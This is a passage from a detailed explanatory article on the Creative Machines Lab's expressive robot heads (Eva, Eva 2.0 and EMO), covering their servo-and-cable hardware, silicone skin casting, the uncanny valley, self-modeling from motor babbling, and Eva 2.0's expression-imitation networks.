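# Columbia's EMO Robot Face: Its Hardware and the Machines It Came From

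## What EMO is and why robot faces are hard to build

EMO is a robotic head with a soft silicone face. Engineers at Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab in New York built it to study how a machine can communicate through facial expression as well as speech. Yuhang Hu led the research as a doctoral student of Hod Lipson, the mechanical engineer who directs the lab. According to Columbia's announcement, *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024), the head has 26 actuators (motors that produce its movements), a skin that attaches with magnets, and a camera in the pupil of each eye.

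The lab reached this design in stages. It published Eva, a cheap open-source head, in June 2020, and Eva 2.0, which copied people's expressions, in 2021. EMO followed in March 2024 with a smile timed to coincide with a person's, and in January 2026 the lab presented a face that moves its lips to speech. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not call this last machine EMO in its main text. The name comes from *hello world_*, the Creative Machines Lab's web page for an album of AI-generated songs, and from Lipson, who wrote of "our robot" EMO in an email that appears in The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*. The lab therefore uses the name EMO for both the 2024 and 2026 heads.

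### Skin, motors and viewers

*Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), the paper that introduced EMO, separates the mechanical difficulty of moving a face that can make many expressions from the difficulty of choosing which expression to make and when.

The mechanical difficulty starts with the skin. A robot arm is made of rigid parts, so its joint angles determine where the hand is. A silicone face has no such simple rule, because pulling one point of a cheek also moves and stretches the skin around it, which then pulls back. Hu and colleagues describe elastic skin and lips "tugging back at motors", which makes some movements difficult or impossible, and say the face may lag behind its commands. Animators of digital characters avoid these problems because a face on a screen has no motors with inertia and no parts that can collide.

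Most of the motors in the lab's faces are servo motors, small motors that turn to a commanded angle and hold it. Engineers count a mechanism's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one, and an eyeball that turns sideways and up and down has two. The number of motors may differ from the number of degrees of freedom, since two motors may share one movement, such as opening a heavy jaw.

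How the motor connects to the skin also matters. In a cable-driven face, a wire or cord runs from each motor to a point on the inside of the skin. The cord can pull that point but not push it, so the skin has to spring back on its own, and pushing the lips forward into a pucker is awkward at best. Builders also have to set the rest position of every cord. A linkage is a chain of rigid parts that can both push and pull. Eva and Eva 2.0 moved their skin with wires and cords, while the 2026 lips use linkages.

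According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), a robot face needs many tiny motors that work quickly and silently together under a flexible skin, and all of this has to fit inside a head. Space was so tight in Eva, the robot described in *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (2020), that Faraj, Selamet and colleagues had to assemble its parts in a fixed order. They also redesigned an early eye mechanism because its eyeballs shifted sideways as they turned and would have hit the skull.

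Another difficulty, according to Columbia Engineering, is that viewers forgive a robot's odd walk or clumsy hand but not "the slightest facial malgesture". This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The announcement says that almost half of people's attention in conversation goes to the lips. In support, Hu and colleagues cite a finding that people spend 50 to 55 percent of viewing time on the mouth region, but that figure comes from noisy surroundings, where people depend on the lips more than usual. It seems safer to say, as they also do, that viewers readily notice lips that stay slightly open on an "m" or a "b", because those sounds require full closure.

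### The uncanny valley

Robot designers usually discuss such reactions in terms of the uncanny valley. Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in 1970 in an obscure Japanese journal. According to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), Mori called it *bukimi no tani*, and the English phrase comes from a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of Mori's essay, plots people's affinity for an object against its likeness to a human being. An industrial robot arm lies near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity drops below zero, and it recovers only as the object comes close to a healthy living person. Mori's example for the bottom of the curve is a prosthetic hand that looks real at a glance but feels cold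 and limp in a handshake.

Mori thought movement exaggerates the uncanny valley curve in both directions, and his best illustration is a face. Engineers built a robot for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face to make it smile. Its designer held that the speed of a smile is crucial. At half speed, the same smile looked creepy. A builder can therefore get every position of the skin right and still fail because the timing is wrong.

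Mori admitted that he had not thought deeply about why people react this way, but he had no doubt that the eerie feeling belongs to an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses and members of other species. Faraj and colleagues describe his hypothesis a little differently, as an instinct to avoid diseased individuals. They add that researchers have reproduced the effect in a variety of settings, but that its exact nature and cause are "still under debate". Mori's essay contains examples but no measurements, so the curve is better read as a conjecture than as a law with a known shape.

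Mori concluded from this that designers should aim for the first hill, where likeness is moderate and affinity is fairly high, rather than risk trying to reach the second. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, interprets him as saying that androids risk looking eerie and cannot become indistinguishable from people, whereas recognisably robotic humanoids can evoke affinity without that risk. Eva's designers followed this advice and dyed its skin blue.

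With EMO, the stated goal became to cross the uncanny valley. Lipson told The Debrief that EMO is on the path to crossing it, and that he thinks "half of the problem is lip motion" because people in conversation look at the speaker's lips half the time. That inference seems too quick, because the time people spend looking at the lips does not show how much of the eeriness the lips cause. Eyes, skin texture or a smile at the wrong speed could each matter more per second of looking.

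### Faces from other laboratories

Expressive robot heads existed well before Eva, and their builders mostly decided in advance what the face would do. The classic example is Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Smile Like You Mean It*, explain that Kismet's designers defined a set of basic facial postures and arranged them in a three-dimensional space. The software produced a wide variety of faces, but only by blending neighbouring postures from that set.

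The Geminoids, from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratories in Japan, are lifelike copies of particular people, and a human operator can supply their expressions. Faraj and colleagues describe a project in which a facial recognition system tracks a remote person, ideally the one the robot resembles, and the Geminoid mimics that person's expressions and mouth movements. The result can look natural because a person supplies the timing, but the method doesn't show how a robot could do the same alone. The hardware is also expensive. Faraj and colleagues list one model, the Geminoid DK, at 165,000 dollars in their comparison of existing heads.

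Sophia, Hanson Robotics' best-known robot, has 34 servo motors and a skin made of a rubbery material called Frubber. Faraj and colleagues report that it has 62 facial expressions and uses machine learning to communicate. Having a countable set of expressions suggests that they were prepared in advance and that the learning applies to conversation rather than to moving the skin, but Hanson's designs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check.

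Chen and colleagues object that programming expressions in advance takes long trial and error and doesn't help the robot make new ones. They were presenting a rival method, but their objection applies to any face with many motors. Some groups had already tried using software to find the motor commands. One searched for a matching expression with a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The search was slower for more complex robots and could not run during a live interaction. Another group calculated the commands from equations for the robot's mechanism, but someone has to derive those equations first.

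### Robots that model their own bodies

Lipson's group could draw on a different approach from work on robot arms and legs. It begins with motor babbling, in which the robot makes random movements while a sensor or camera records the result of each one. This produces pairs of a command *a* and its result *x*, from which software can learn two kinds of model. A self-model, *x* ≈ f(*a*), predicts the result of a command, such as how the body will look after the motors turn a given amount. An inverse model, *a* ≈ g(*x*), takes a desired appearance and returns the commands that should produce it.

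Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, model the robot separately from its task because tasks and surroundings change often while the body stays roughly constant. A tennis player who takes up badminton must learn new rules but already knows how to run across a court.

Lipson had pursued the idea since his years at Cornell University. In 2006 he, Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It made one random movement, and the software generated 15 candidate models, each a different arrangement of limbs that might explain the tilt readings. The software then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since testing it would best expose the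 wrong models. The robot performed that movement, the software revised the candidates, and the cycle repeated until the robot had made 16 movements. The software then used the best model as a simulator to work out a way of walking.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot used the same cycle to infer that the limb was shorter and produce a new gait. Bongard told Scientific American that it mattered that the robot needed so few movements because a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff if it had to run hundreds of thousands of trials.

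The method did better than two versions that chose their movements at random, but it found the correct arrangement of limbs in only 13 of 30 runs, against 7 and 8 for the random versions. After the damage, its estimate of the leg's length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. For the walking tests, the researchers used the model from their most successful run, which they identified by how closely its candidate models agreed.

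By 2019 the lab, now at Columbia, had replaced the explicit arrangements of limbs with a neural network. According to Columbia Engineering's *Unshackling Robots*, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had an arm with four degrees of freedom move at random along about a thousand paths of a hundred points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres. The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, and succeeded 44 percent of the time when it relied on the model alone. When the researchers swapped in a deformed part, retraining restored most of the arm's performance. Columbia Engineering calls such machines "self-aware", but the tests measured only positions and completed tasks.

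The next self-models used vision. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a paper from outside the lab, describes a general shift from modelling one quantity, such as tilt or hand position, to modelling the whole body. As an example, it cites a 2022 study in which Boyuan Chen and colleagues modelled the shape of a four-jointed robot from images. Their setup needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras.

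Hu, Lin and Lipson cut this to one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; final journal version February 2025). Their network takes a point in space and the arm's four joint angles, and estimates whether the arm occupies that point (the density, σ) and whether the camera could see it there (the visibility, α). To predict a pixel, the software multiplies these two estimates at each of 64 points along a line of sight from the camera and adds up the products, *P* = Σσα. Doing this for every pixel gives a predicted silhouette. Training reduces the squared difference between that silhouette and the real one, so the network learns a three-dimensional shape from flat pictures.

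The trained model let the arm trace a spiral and avoid obstacles whose positions the researchers supplied. For the spiral, the software adjusted the joint angles step by step until the predicted position of the arm's tip matched the target. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predicted silhouettes stopped matching the real ones, and training the model on new images made them match again.

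Hu and colleagues used 12,000 images, including 2,000 for testing, of an arm painted black and blue against a plain background, although Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes the robot as learning from "just a short video clip". Their equations also build in the rotations of the first two joints, one sideways and one up and down, even though they present the method as free of prior knowledge about how the arm moves. The controlled images and built-in rotations are reasonable choices for an experiment, but a robot in a cluttered kitchen would not have either.

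In the second paper of 2025, the egocentric study, Hu and colleagues put the camera on the robot, a four-legged machine with 12 motors, to film the ground in front of it. The network used five successive images and a proposed set of motor commands to predict how the body would shift and turn. About five times a second, the software compared 100 proposals, and the robot carried out the one that best suited the task. The network started without knowledge of the body, but most of its learning took place in a simulator that already contained the shape of the robot's main body and the measured weight of its parts.

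The researchers ran the damage test on the real robot. They replaced its right hind leg with a shortened one, which made it veer to the right. A second network estimated from the images how the robot had actually moved, and the mismatch with the predicted movement revealed the fault. About 30 minutes of babbling, or 7,000 steps, provided enough data to retrain the model and get the robot moving forward again.

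### From limbs to faces

The face projects adopted babbling and the camera from earlier robots. Evarts describes EMO making random movements in front of a camera for a few hours, until its software had learned which commands go with which expressions, and reports that the team calls this "self modeling". Hu and colleagues also present a learned self-model as a way to handle the pull of the skin, and they cite the robots of 2006, 2022 and 2025 as its source. With this method, researchers don't have to write an equation for silicone, because the pictures show whatever the skin does to a movement. They don't have to label the pictures either, since the robot's own commands serve as the labels.

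A face has more possible positions to explore than an arm, however. Four joints that move in steps of nine degrees across a half circle allow about 194,000 combinations, few enough for Hu and colleagues to sweep the whole range. Ten motors with only five settings each, as in Eva 2.0, already allow nearly ten million, and EMO has 26 motors. Babbling can sample only a small fraction of these combinations, so the network has to estimate the rest. According to Hu (2024), in *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression*, EMO made only symmetrical expressions during data collection, which the team thought would cover most situations and allow a smaller model.

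The faces also rely on the inverse model more than the arm and the walking robot did. Those machines predicted the outcomes of possible commands and searched for a good one. An inverse model produces the commands in a single pass, which suits a face that must respond while a person is still smiling. But two different sets of commands may produce nearly the same expression, and a network trained on both may output commands in between that don't produce that expression.

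The 2006 robot limited the number of movements it needed by deliberately choosing the most informative one each time, but the lab's faces did not adopt this method. Eva 2.0 collected its data purely at random, and the lip-sync face began the same way. Random movement is practical for a head on a table, which can move for hours without falling.

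## Eva, a 900-dollar open-source head, 2020

Eva, the lab's first published face, made expressions that its designers had worked out beforehand and written into Python programs. It had no camera and did not learn to control itself. Eva is important to the later heads because of its hardware, some of which the lab kept and much of which it replaced.

According to Evarts's *The Robot Smiled Back* (2021), Lipson traced the idea to the other robots in his lab, which he and his students noticed had plastic googly eyes. In a grocery store, he also saw restocking robots with name badges, one of them in a hand-knitted cap. People seemed to want their machines to have eyes and a name, so he wondered why his lab shouldn't build a robot with a properly expressive face.

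Zanwar Faraj, then an undergraduate, led the students who built the mechanism. They spent weeks tugging on cables to make the head smile, frown or look upset. One day, Lipson recalled, Eva suddenly gave him a big smile, and he smiled back by reflex, although he knew its smile was purely mechanical.

The announcement dates the design paper to April 2021, apparently the date of the journal issue, but the paper had been online since June 2020.

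### Why the team published the design

Faraj and colleagues begin by observing that most machine-learning software is open source, while the expressive robots on which researchers might try it are expensive and their designs are secret. A group without ties to Hanson Robotics or Ishiguro's laboratories has to build its own head from scratch. Some companies rent out their humanoids, but a rented robot is little use for years of academic work.

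The team compared Eva with 13 other robots and found no other open-source design. The few for sale had other drawbacks. Professor Einstein, a 200-dollar walking toy from Hanson Robotics, has only five motors in its face and depends largely on the company's own app. The team also thought it was too small to provoke as strong a reaction as a life-size head can. Telenoid R4, from Ishiguro's laboratories, cost 8,000 dollars and had limited facial expressions.

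The team released Eva under the BSD 3-Clause licence, which lets anyone use and change the design as long as they keep the copyright notice. The files include drawings of the head and of the rig for casting its skin, along with sample programs and a demonstration video.

The 900-dollar price is consistent with the published parts list, which adds up to roughly 760 dollars, plus about 120 for 3D-printer plastic. The 25 servo motors cost 90 dollars in total, only a little more than the Raspberry Pi kit, the small computer that controls them. The price covers only materials. A builder also needs a 3D printer that can make parts 11 inches tall, a laser cutter and, for the eyeballs and one plate of the casting rig, a milling machine. The Geminoid DK costs far more than Eva, but it is a complete robot with a body. Still, a university workshop could afford Eva but not normally a Geminoid.

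### The 25 servos

Twelve servos move the silicone mask. Nine sit in a bank at the top of the skull, and three in a smaller bank on the jaw, where they pull the lower part of the face. Two more turn the jaw.

Five servos move the eyes and eyelids. One turns both eyeballs up and down together, two turn the left and right eyeballs sideways separately, and two move the eyelids. Eva can therefore cross its eyes, but it cannot look up with only one of them. The remaining six servos move the neck.

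In the news report *Robots are learning to smile and it's making humans cringe*, Wells correctly gives the face 12 actuators but later wrongly lists 42 "muscles" under the skin, which is close to the number Evarts gives for the human face.

When a program sends Eva a command to raise the inner ends of its eyebrows, the Raspberry Pi passes it to one of two driver boards stacked on top of it, and the board turns a servo in the upper bank. The servo's shaft has a small arm, called a horn, with two steel wires screwed to it. As the horn turns, it pulls both wires.

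Each wire runs through a narrow Teflon tube to a hole in the front of the skull. This tube, called a Bowden tube, works like the casing of a bicycle's brake cable: the wire can follow a curved path through the crowded head and still pull at the far end. Past the hole, the wire ends at a strip of cloth glued to the inside of the mask. Pulling the wire moves the strip and the skin around it towards the hole, by at most 15 millimetres. When the servo reverses, the wire goes slack and the skin springs back.

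The two wires from each servo go to matching points on the left and right of the face. Faraj and colleagues chose this arrangement so that both sides move in every expression. It also halves the number of motors, since 12 servos move 24 points. But because each servo's angle sets the pull on both sides, no program can make Eva raise one eyebrow or smirk. The eyes are the only exception, so Eva can wink.

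Eva's servos can stop at many angles, so the number of possible settings is huge, but each setting combines the same 12 symmetrical pulls with movements of the jaw and eyes. The robot's expressions are therefore limited, although Boyuan Chen, who worked on both Evas, told Wells that there were no limits because the team did not know how many expressions it could make.

### Choosing the movements

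With only 12 servos for the mask, the designers had to choose which facial movements to reproduce. They used the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a method for describing those movements. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced it in 1978, building on earlier work by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. Its current manual, last revised in 2002, is 527 pages long, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*.

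FACS breaks an expression into numbered action units, each the contraction or relaxation of one facial muscle or a small group of them. Faraj and colleagues count 46 units. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a systematic review, lists nine for the upper face and 18 for the lower, with separate codes for movements such as those of the head and eyes, so the total depends on what is included.

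Joy needs two action units. Unit 12 uses the zygomaticus major, which runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth, to pull the mouth corners up and back. Unit 6 uses the muscle around the eye to lift the cheeks. *Application of facial neuromuscular electrical stimulation (fNMES) in psychophysiological research*, a review of experiments that move facial muscles with small currents, associates unit 12 with happiness, especially when unit 6 accompanies it. A smile without raised cheeks tends to look merely polite. To make Eva look happy, a program turns two mask servos, which pull four wires.

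Surprise combines four action units. Units 1 and 2 raise the inner and outer ends of the eyebrows, unit 5 raises the upper eyelids, and unit 26 drops the jaw. Eva pulls on the mask to raise the eyebrows, but moves the eyelids and jaw with their own servos. The expression uses six motors in total.

The designers wrote a similar recipe for each of six emotions:

| Emotion | Action units | Movements |
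|---|---|---|
| Joy | 6, 12 | cheeks up, mouth corners up and back |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | inner and outer brows up, upper lids up, jaw down |
| Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5, 20, 26 | as for surprise, with brows also drawn down and lips stretched sideways |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 11, 15 | inner brows up, brows drawn down, folds beside the nose deeper, mouth corners down |
| Disgust | 9, 15, 16, 26 | nose wrinkled, mouth corners and lower lip down, jaw down |
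| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 10, 26 | brows down, upper lids up, lids tight, upper lip up, jaw down |

These recipes use 14 action units. Two belong to the eyelids and the jaw, leaving 12, the same as the number of servos in the mask. The drawings still show space for a thirteenth mask servo, meant for an action unit that the team later found nonessential.

Programs can also combine recipes for different emotions. Raising the mouth corners and eyebrows together makes the face look happily surprised, but not every pair of emotions produces a recognisable expression.

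Eva's recipe for fear contains everything in its recipe for surprise. The designers admit that the two expressions needed to be more distinct, and suggest opening the eyelids wider for fear. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a later head. When 60 people were shown unlabelled pictures of that robot's expressions, fear had the lowest recognition rate, at 70 percent, and seven people mistook it for surprise. The later head has different machinery from Eva's, so the confusion may arise partly because fear and surprise look similar on any face.

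The choice of six emotions also faces a more basic objection. Faraj and colleagues built Eva on the view, which they attribute to Ekman, that all facial expressions can be linked to these six. FACS does not include that claim. IEEE's *Action units* describes the units as anatomical rather than interpretive, meaning that they identify a movement but not what it expresses. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, report decades of criticism of the idea that each emotion has its own standard facial expression. People show emotion in more varied ways, with the whole body, and in movements that unfold over time.

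This criticism applies more to the emotion labels than to the motors, since a servo that raises the inner eyebrows is useful whatever raised eyebrows mean. But the designers left out movements that the six emotions didn't require. Eva has no servo to pucker the lips or press them firmly together, and both movements matter for speech.

### What the failed prototypes taught

The team tried two other materials before silicone. One was a mask 3D-printed in TangoBlack+, a rubbery material, and the other was an off-the-shelf latex mask. Both looked enough like the surface of a face, but they were far too rigid for the motors to pull into an expression. Silicone was harder to make into a mask, but the team chose it because it stretches much more like skin.

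The mask also caved inwards when the motors pulled. The first skull followed the general shape of a human face but didn't match any particular mask, and the skin sank into the gaps between the two. This happened with both latex and silicone, so the team could rule out the material as the cause. They then designed the skull and mask from the same face profile, so that the skin has something firm behind it wherever a wire pulls.

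Each new version of the skull took a lot of printing time and plastic. For the final design, the team divided the skull into four pieces and a separate jaw, and attached the internal mechanisms with small acrylic plates. If one mechanism changed size, they could laser-cut a new plate and leave the rest of the skull unchanged.

The prototype's neck failed under the weight of the head. The neck is a Stewart platform, a plate carried on six movable legs, each driven by a servo. Moving the legs in different combinations can shift the plate in any direction and also tilt or turn it, which gives six degrees of freedom. Designers like this mechanism for precise work with light loads, but Eva's head, full of motors, was too heavy for such small servos. Just holding it up brought them to their stall torque, the point at which a motor can no longer turn.

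The team put three springs between the plates to carry most of the weight, so that the servos only had to steer. The springs slightly reduce the neck's precision and range, but they let it safely support 4.54 kilograms, more than three times the 1.37 kilograms of parts that rest on it. A wide acrylic base keeps the robot from tipping over when it bows its head.

### Casting the mask and making it blue

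The mask is made with two 3D-printed moulds shaped like the front of the skull and the jaw. One is hollow, and the other is a solid face that fits inside it. The gap between them, about two millimetres, sets the thickness of the skin.

The builder sprays the hollow mould with a release agent to keep the silicone from sticking, and mixes blue pigment into EcoFlex 00-30, a very soft silicone. The builder pours in the mixture and tilts the mould until the silicone covers most of the surface, then lowers the solid, face-shaped mould into place and tightens nuts on threaded rods to press the two together. The silicone takes at least four hours to set. When the moulds are separated, the mask stays on the solid one.

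Fitting the mask to the head is fiddly. The builder glues the wires to the inside of the mask with cloth strips, threads each one through its own hole and tube, and screws it to the correct servo. The wires near the jaw must go in first and those near the eyes last. The shopping list also includes false eyelashes and an eyebrow product from cosmetics suppliers.

The documented reason for Eva's blue skin is the uncanny valley. The latex prototype had a realistic skin tone, and the team found it somewhat unsettling. They lacked the time and budget for a highly realistic head, so they made Eva obviously artificial. They dyed the skin blue, left the neck, the back of the skull and the computer's wires exposed, and gave the head no torso. They also gave it a woman's name and slightly feminine features, citing a 2009 study in which people found female humanoids slightly more credible and engaging,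 but they describe this as a minor consideration.

Two other explanations for the blue circulated later. Chen told Wells that the lab's fondness for the film *Avatar* partly influenced the choice, which is plausible and consistent with the paper. A Toronto news report, *robot can mimic your facial expression watching you*, said the colour was inspired by the Blue Man Group, silent performers with blue faces. This explanation is weaker because Evarts had written only that Eva strongly resembled the performers, and the reporter may have turned the resemblance into a cause. The report also wrongly gives the first Eva's price for a head with nylon cables and ten facial motors, which is Eva 2.0.

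### Speech

Eva speaks through a small loudspeaker inside its neck. Text-to-speech software produces the voice, and two jaw servos open and close the mouth along with it. This gives viewers a rough cue that the robot is talking, but the mouth shape reveals hardly anything about the sound. An "oo" and an "ah" differ mainly in the lips, and Eva cannot push its lips forward.

Even the jaw moved less than the designers wanted. It turns only about 15 degrees because the mask resists stretching and the servos are too weak to stretch it further. Faraj and colleagues suggest stronger motors, a thinner mask or a weight on the jaw to stretch the skin in advance. Chen and colleagues later reached 20 degrees with Eva 2.0. Faraj's team also wanted to coordinate the jaw better with the audio to improve "the illusion of speech". The servo noise could distract a listener, and the quickest remedy was to turn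 up the loudspeaker.

Moving only the jaw remains a common shortcut. Fonseka and colleagues measure the loudness of their robot receptionist's voice every ten milliseconds and open its jaw accordingly.

### What the tests and rebuilds found

Faraj and colleagues judged Eva's expressions mostly by eye. Their evidence is photographs of a neutral face and the six emotions, along with a video. They did not report asking viewers to name the expressions, and Lipson's reflexive smile is one man's reaction to his own lab's robot. The paper shows that the motors move the skin in the intended places, but it does not measure how well people understand the expressions.

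The mechanical measurements are more solid. The eyeballs turn through about 45 degrees both horizontally and vertically, and each eyelid through about 70. The neck nods through about 30 degrees and turns through about 45. The servos and cooling fan draw 7.65 amperes at a reasonable maximum. At an unlikely extreme they draw 9.17, which the 10-ampere power supply can still provide. Eva ran through all its expressions, movements and speech for three hours without a break in an air-conditioned room. Heat was the main worry, and the designers advise against running it continuously for longer.

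A more demanding test would separate the skin's effect from that of the motors. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System* (2026) describes such a test for another face, which moves its silicone skin with wires. Its builders pulled each wire on the bare mechanism and checked for the intended muscle movement, then attached the skin and repeated the check for 47 action units. If a movement appeared in the first check but not in the second, the skin was the cause. Eva's skin can move at most 15 millimetres, but there is no similar account of how much movement is lost between each of the 12 pulls and the surface.

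Eva's largest shortcoming was that it had no camera or microphone, so it could not perceive anything. Fonseka and colleagues describe it as lacking gaze control and verbal interaction. This is slightly unfair, because Eva can turn its eyes and speak, but it cannot look at a person or answer one. Its designers accepted that they would have to fix this before Eva could be used for "substantive AI research", which was why they had published it.

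Two groups outside Columbia have used the published files. In *The building of the Eva Face*, Yunyang Di and Jingwei Peng of ShanghaiTech University describe trying to rebuild the head. They had to alter some printed parts by hand to make them fit together. When they attached threads directly to the silicone, each pull only dented the skin at one point. They added gauze to spread the force, as the cloth strips do in the original, but only the area around the eyes moved satisfactorily, and they saw hardly any change elsewhere.

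They had made important substitutions, using cotton thread instead of the original's steel wire and a different kind of silicone, and they tried to move only nine action units. One of Eva's authors, whom they met, advised them to use conduits to reach distant points on the face. The published design uses Teflon tubes for this. Their result is therefore poor evidence of how a faithful copy would perform. It does suggest that builders need some practical skill in transmitting a pull to soft skin, as well as the materials and drawings.

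Di and Peng also tried to train a model to control their head. Whenever a thread loosened or a motor broke, the same command produced a different expression, and the model's earlier training no longer applied. The Eva author they consulted recognised the problem and suggested replacing some of the threads with pneumatic parts, which a builder can swap without changing how the face responds. Steel wire should slip less than cotton, but any face that depends on the exact length of a cord has this weakness to some degree.

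Fonseka and colleagues used less of Eva's design but made more progress with it. They modified the published mould to cast their robot receptionist's skin and designed a new mechanism behind it, with separate motors for each side of the lips and each eyebrow.

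## Eva 2.0 learns to copy human expressions, 2021

Eva 2.0, the lab's second head, learned to control its own skin. Given a picture of a person's face, its software works out motor commands for a similar expression, so nobody has to program those commands for joy or fear in advance. Boyuan Chen, who led the software work, and his colleagues released a paper on Eva 2.0 in May 2021, a few days before its presentation at ICRA, a large robotics conference. Chen's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Towards Generalist Robots through Visual World Modeling*, repeats the experiments and explains why a soft face needs a different kind of self-model from an arm.

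### The rebuilt head

The team kept Eva's small MG90S servos but designed a new skull. Its shape leaves the mechanisms more room to move and lets the mask fit more tightly, which gives the face a smoother surface. The team published this design too, with assembly instructions.

Ten motors move the skin by pulling nylon cords, which run through clear vinyl tubes to pieces of fabric inside the mask. These cords and tubes replace Eva's steel wires and Teflon tubes. Each motor still pulls matching points on the left and right, so this face cannot smirk either. Chen writes that the cords pull the same regions of skin as before, but does not explain how Eva's 12 skin motors became ten. The tubes make the pull less erratic, and Chen says the skin moves in proportion to the motor's angle. Learning depends on this consistency, which Di and Peng's cotton threads lacked.

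Two motors turn each eyeball by up to 20 degrees left, right, up and down. The total range is slightly smaller than the about 45 degrees that Faraj and colleagues measured on the first Eva, but Chen reports that new ball joints and parallel linkages make the movement more stable. The eyeballs no longer share a motor for looking up and down. Two coupled motors open the jaw to 20 degrees, and six more move the neck.

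In *Awakening Facial Emotional Expressions in Human-Robot* (2025), Zhu, Li and colleagues, who built a rival face called Rena, count 22 degrees of freedom in Eva 2.0. That matches the sum of ten for the skin, six for the eyes and eyelids and six for the neck, but leaves out the jaw.

Eva 2.0 still had no camera in its head. A camera in front of the robot recorded it during data collection, and an ordinary colour camera took the pictures of people.

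### Picturing the expression first

To learn imitation directly, a network would need examples that pair a human expression with the correct commands for the robot. No such dataset existed, and making one would have meant adjusting ten motors by hand to match each photograph. Motor babbling provides examples of only the robot's face.

The team therefore split the task in two. One network turns the person's expression into a picture of the robot making that expression, which the team calls a self-image. A second network turns this picture into the commands that should produce the expression.

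Chen traced the idea to his 23 years as a pianist in an interview for *An AI-Driven Robot Smiles Back*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He practises in front of a mirror and, before he goes on stage, pictures how he will look. The thesis gives a more technical reason. Six numbers can describe the position and orientation of a rigid part but not the shape of soft skin, which a picture captures.

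Existing software called OpenPose first locates 53 facial landmarks in the picture of the person and gives each a horizontal position, a vertical position and a confidence score. This discards the lighting, the background and most of the differences between one person's photograph and another's. The software also estimates the angle of the person's head, which controls the robot's neck directly.

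A person's landmarks don't fit the robot's face, so the next step rescales them. If h is a landmark's position on the person and r its position on the robot, then

r = r_min + (h − h_min) × (r_max − r_min) / (h_max − h_min)

The minimum and maximum values are the limits of that landmark's range in sampled pictures of people and of the robot. Scaling between the two ranges turns a person's broadest smile into the broadest smile the robot can make. If the corner of the mouth has a range of 40 pixels in the human pictures but only 12 in the robot's, a corner 30 pixels above the bottom of the human range, three quarters of the way up, goes 9 pixels above the bottom of the robot's range.

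This corrects for the size of the face but may not fully correct for its shape. If the human range comes from several people, the software will register a slight smile on someone whose mouth corners naturally sit high. Chen, Gao and colleagues make this objection to landmarks in general in *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (2026). In one of their examples, the landmarks differ more between a happy narrow face and a happy broad face than between happy and angry expressions on the same broad face.

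Their own method separates expression from face shape. It reduced the variation between people from 7.5 to 4.9 on their measure for happy faces, but only from 8.5 to 8.3 for sad faces. The objection is reasonable, but they do not report applying Eva 2.0's rescaling to the landmarks first, so the size of the problem in Eva 2.0 remains unknown.

The software then draws the rescaled landmarks as an image the same size as the robot's picture. One layer contains a 1 at each landmark and a 0 everywhere else, and another records the confidence scores as shades of grey. Chen explains that a network given a list of coordinates instead would have to learn where each one belongs in a picture, which works poorly in practice.

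The generative network takes this landmark image and a still photograph of the robot. Because the photograph already shows the skull, the blue skin and the background, the network only has to learn how the face changes when the landmarks move. Training reduces the average squared difference between the pixels of the network's picture and those of the real one.

### Choosing one of five positions

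The second network, an inverse model, takes the generated picture as input. Six convolutional layers detect patterns in small areas of the image, and further layers turn the result into 50 numbers, which are the probabilities of five positions (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for each of the ten motors. The software picks the most probable position for each motor and sends the commands to the robot over WiFi.

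Chen decided against predicting an exact angle for each motor because a motor has to turn by a certain amount before the skin moves noticeably and stably, so finer steps seemed to add work without adding visible expressions. That is a fair argument for a face with slack cords and stretchy skin, although the lab's 2026 face uses continuous commands.

Fixed positions may also help when two different commands produce the same expression, because the network can choose one instead of outputting a value between them. But Eva 2.0's network scores each motor separately, so it could still combine part of one command with part of the other. Its training also doesn't account for the order of the positions. If the correct position is 0.25, putting all the probability on 0.5 counts as no better than putting it all on 1.

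### 16,000 random faces

Both networks learned from the same 16,000 random faces that the robot made. For each one, the computer saved the motor commands, a photograph and the landmarks that OpenPose found on the robot. The generative network trained on the landmarks and photographs, and the inverse network on the photographs and commands. The team used 14,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and 1,000 for the final tests.

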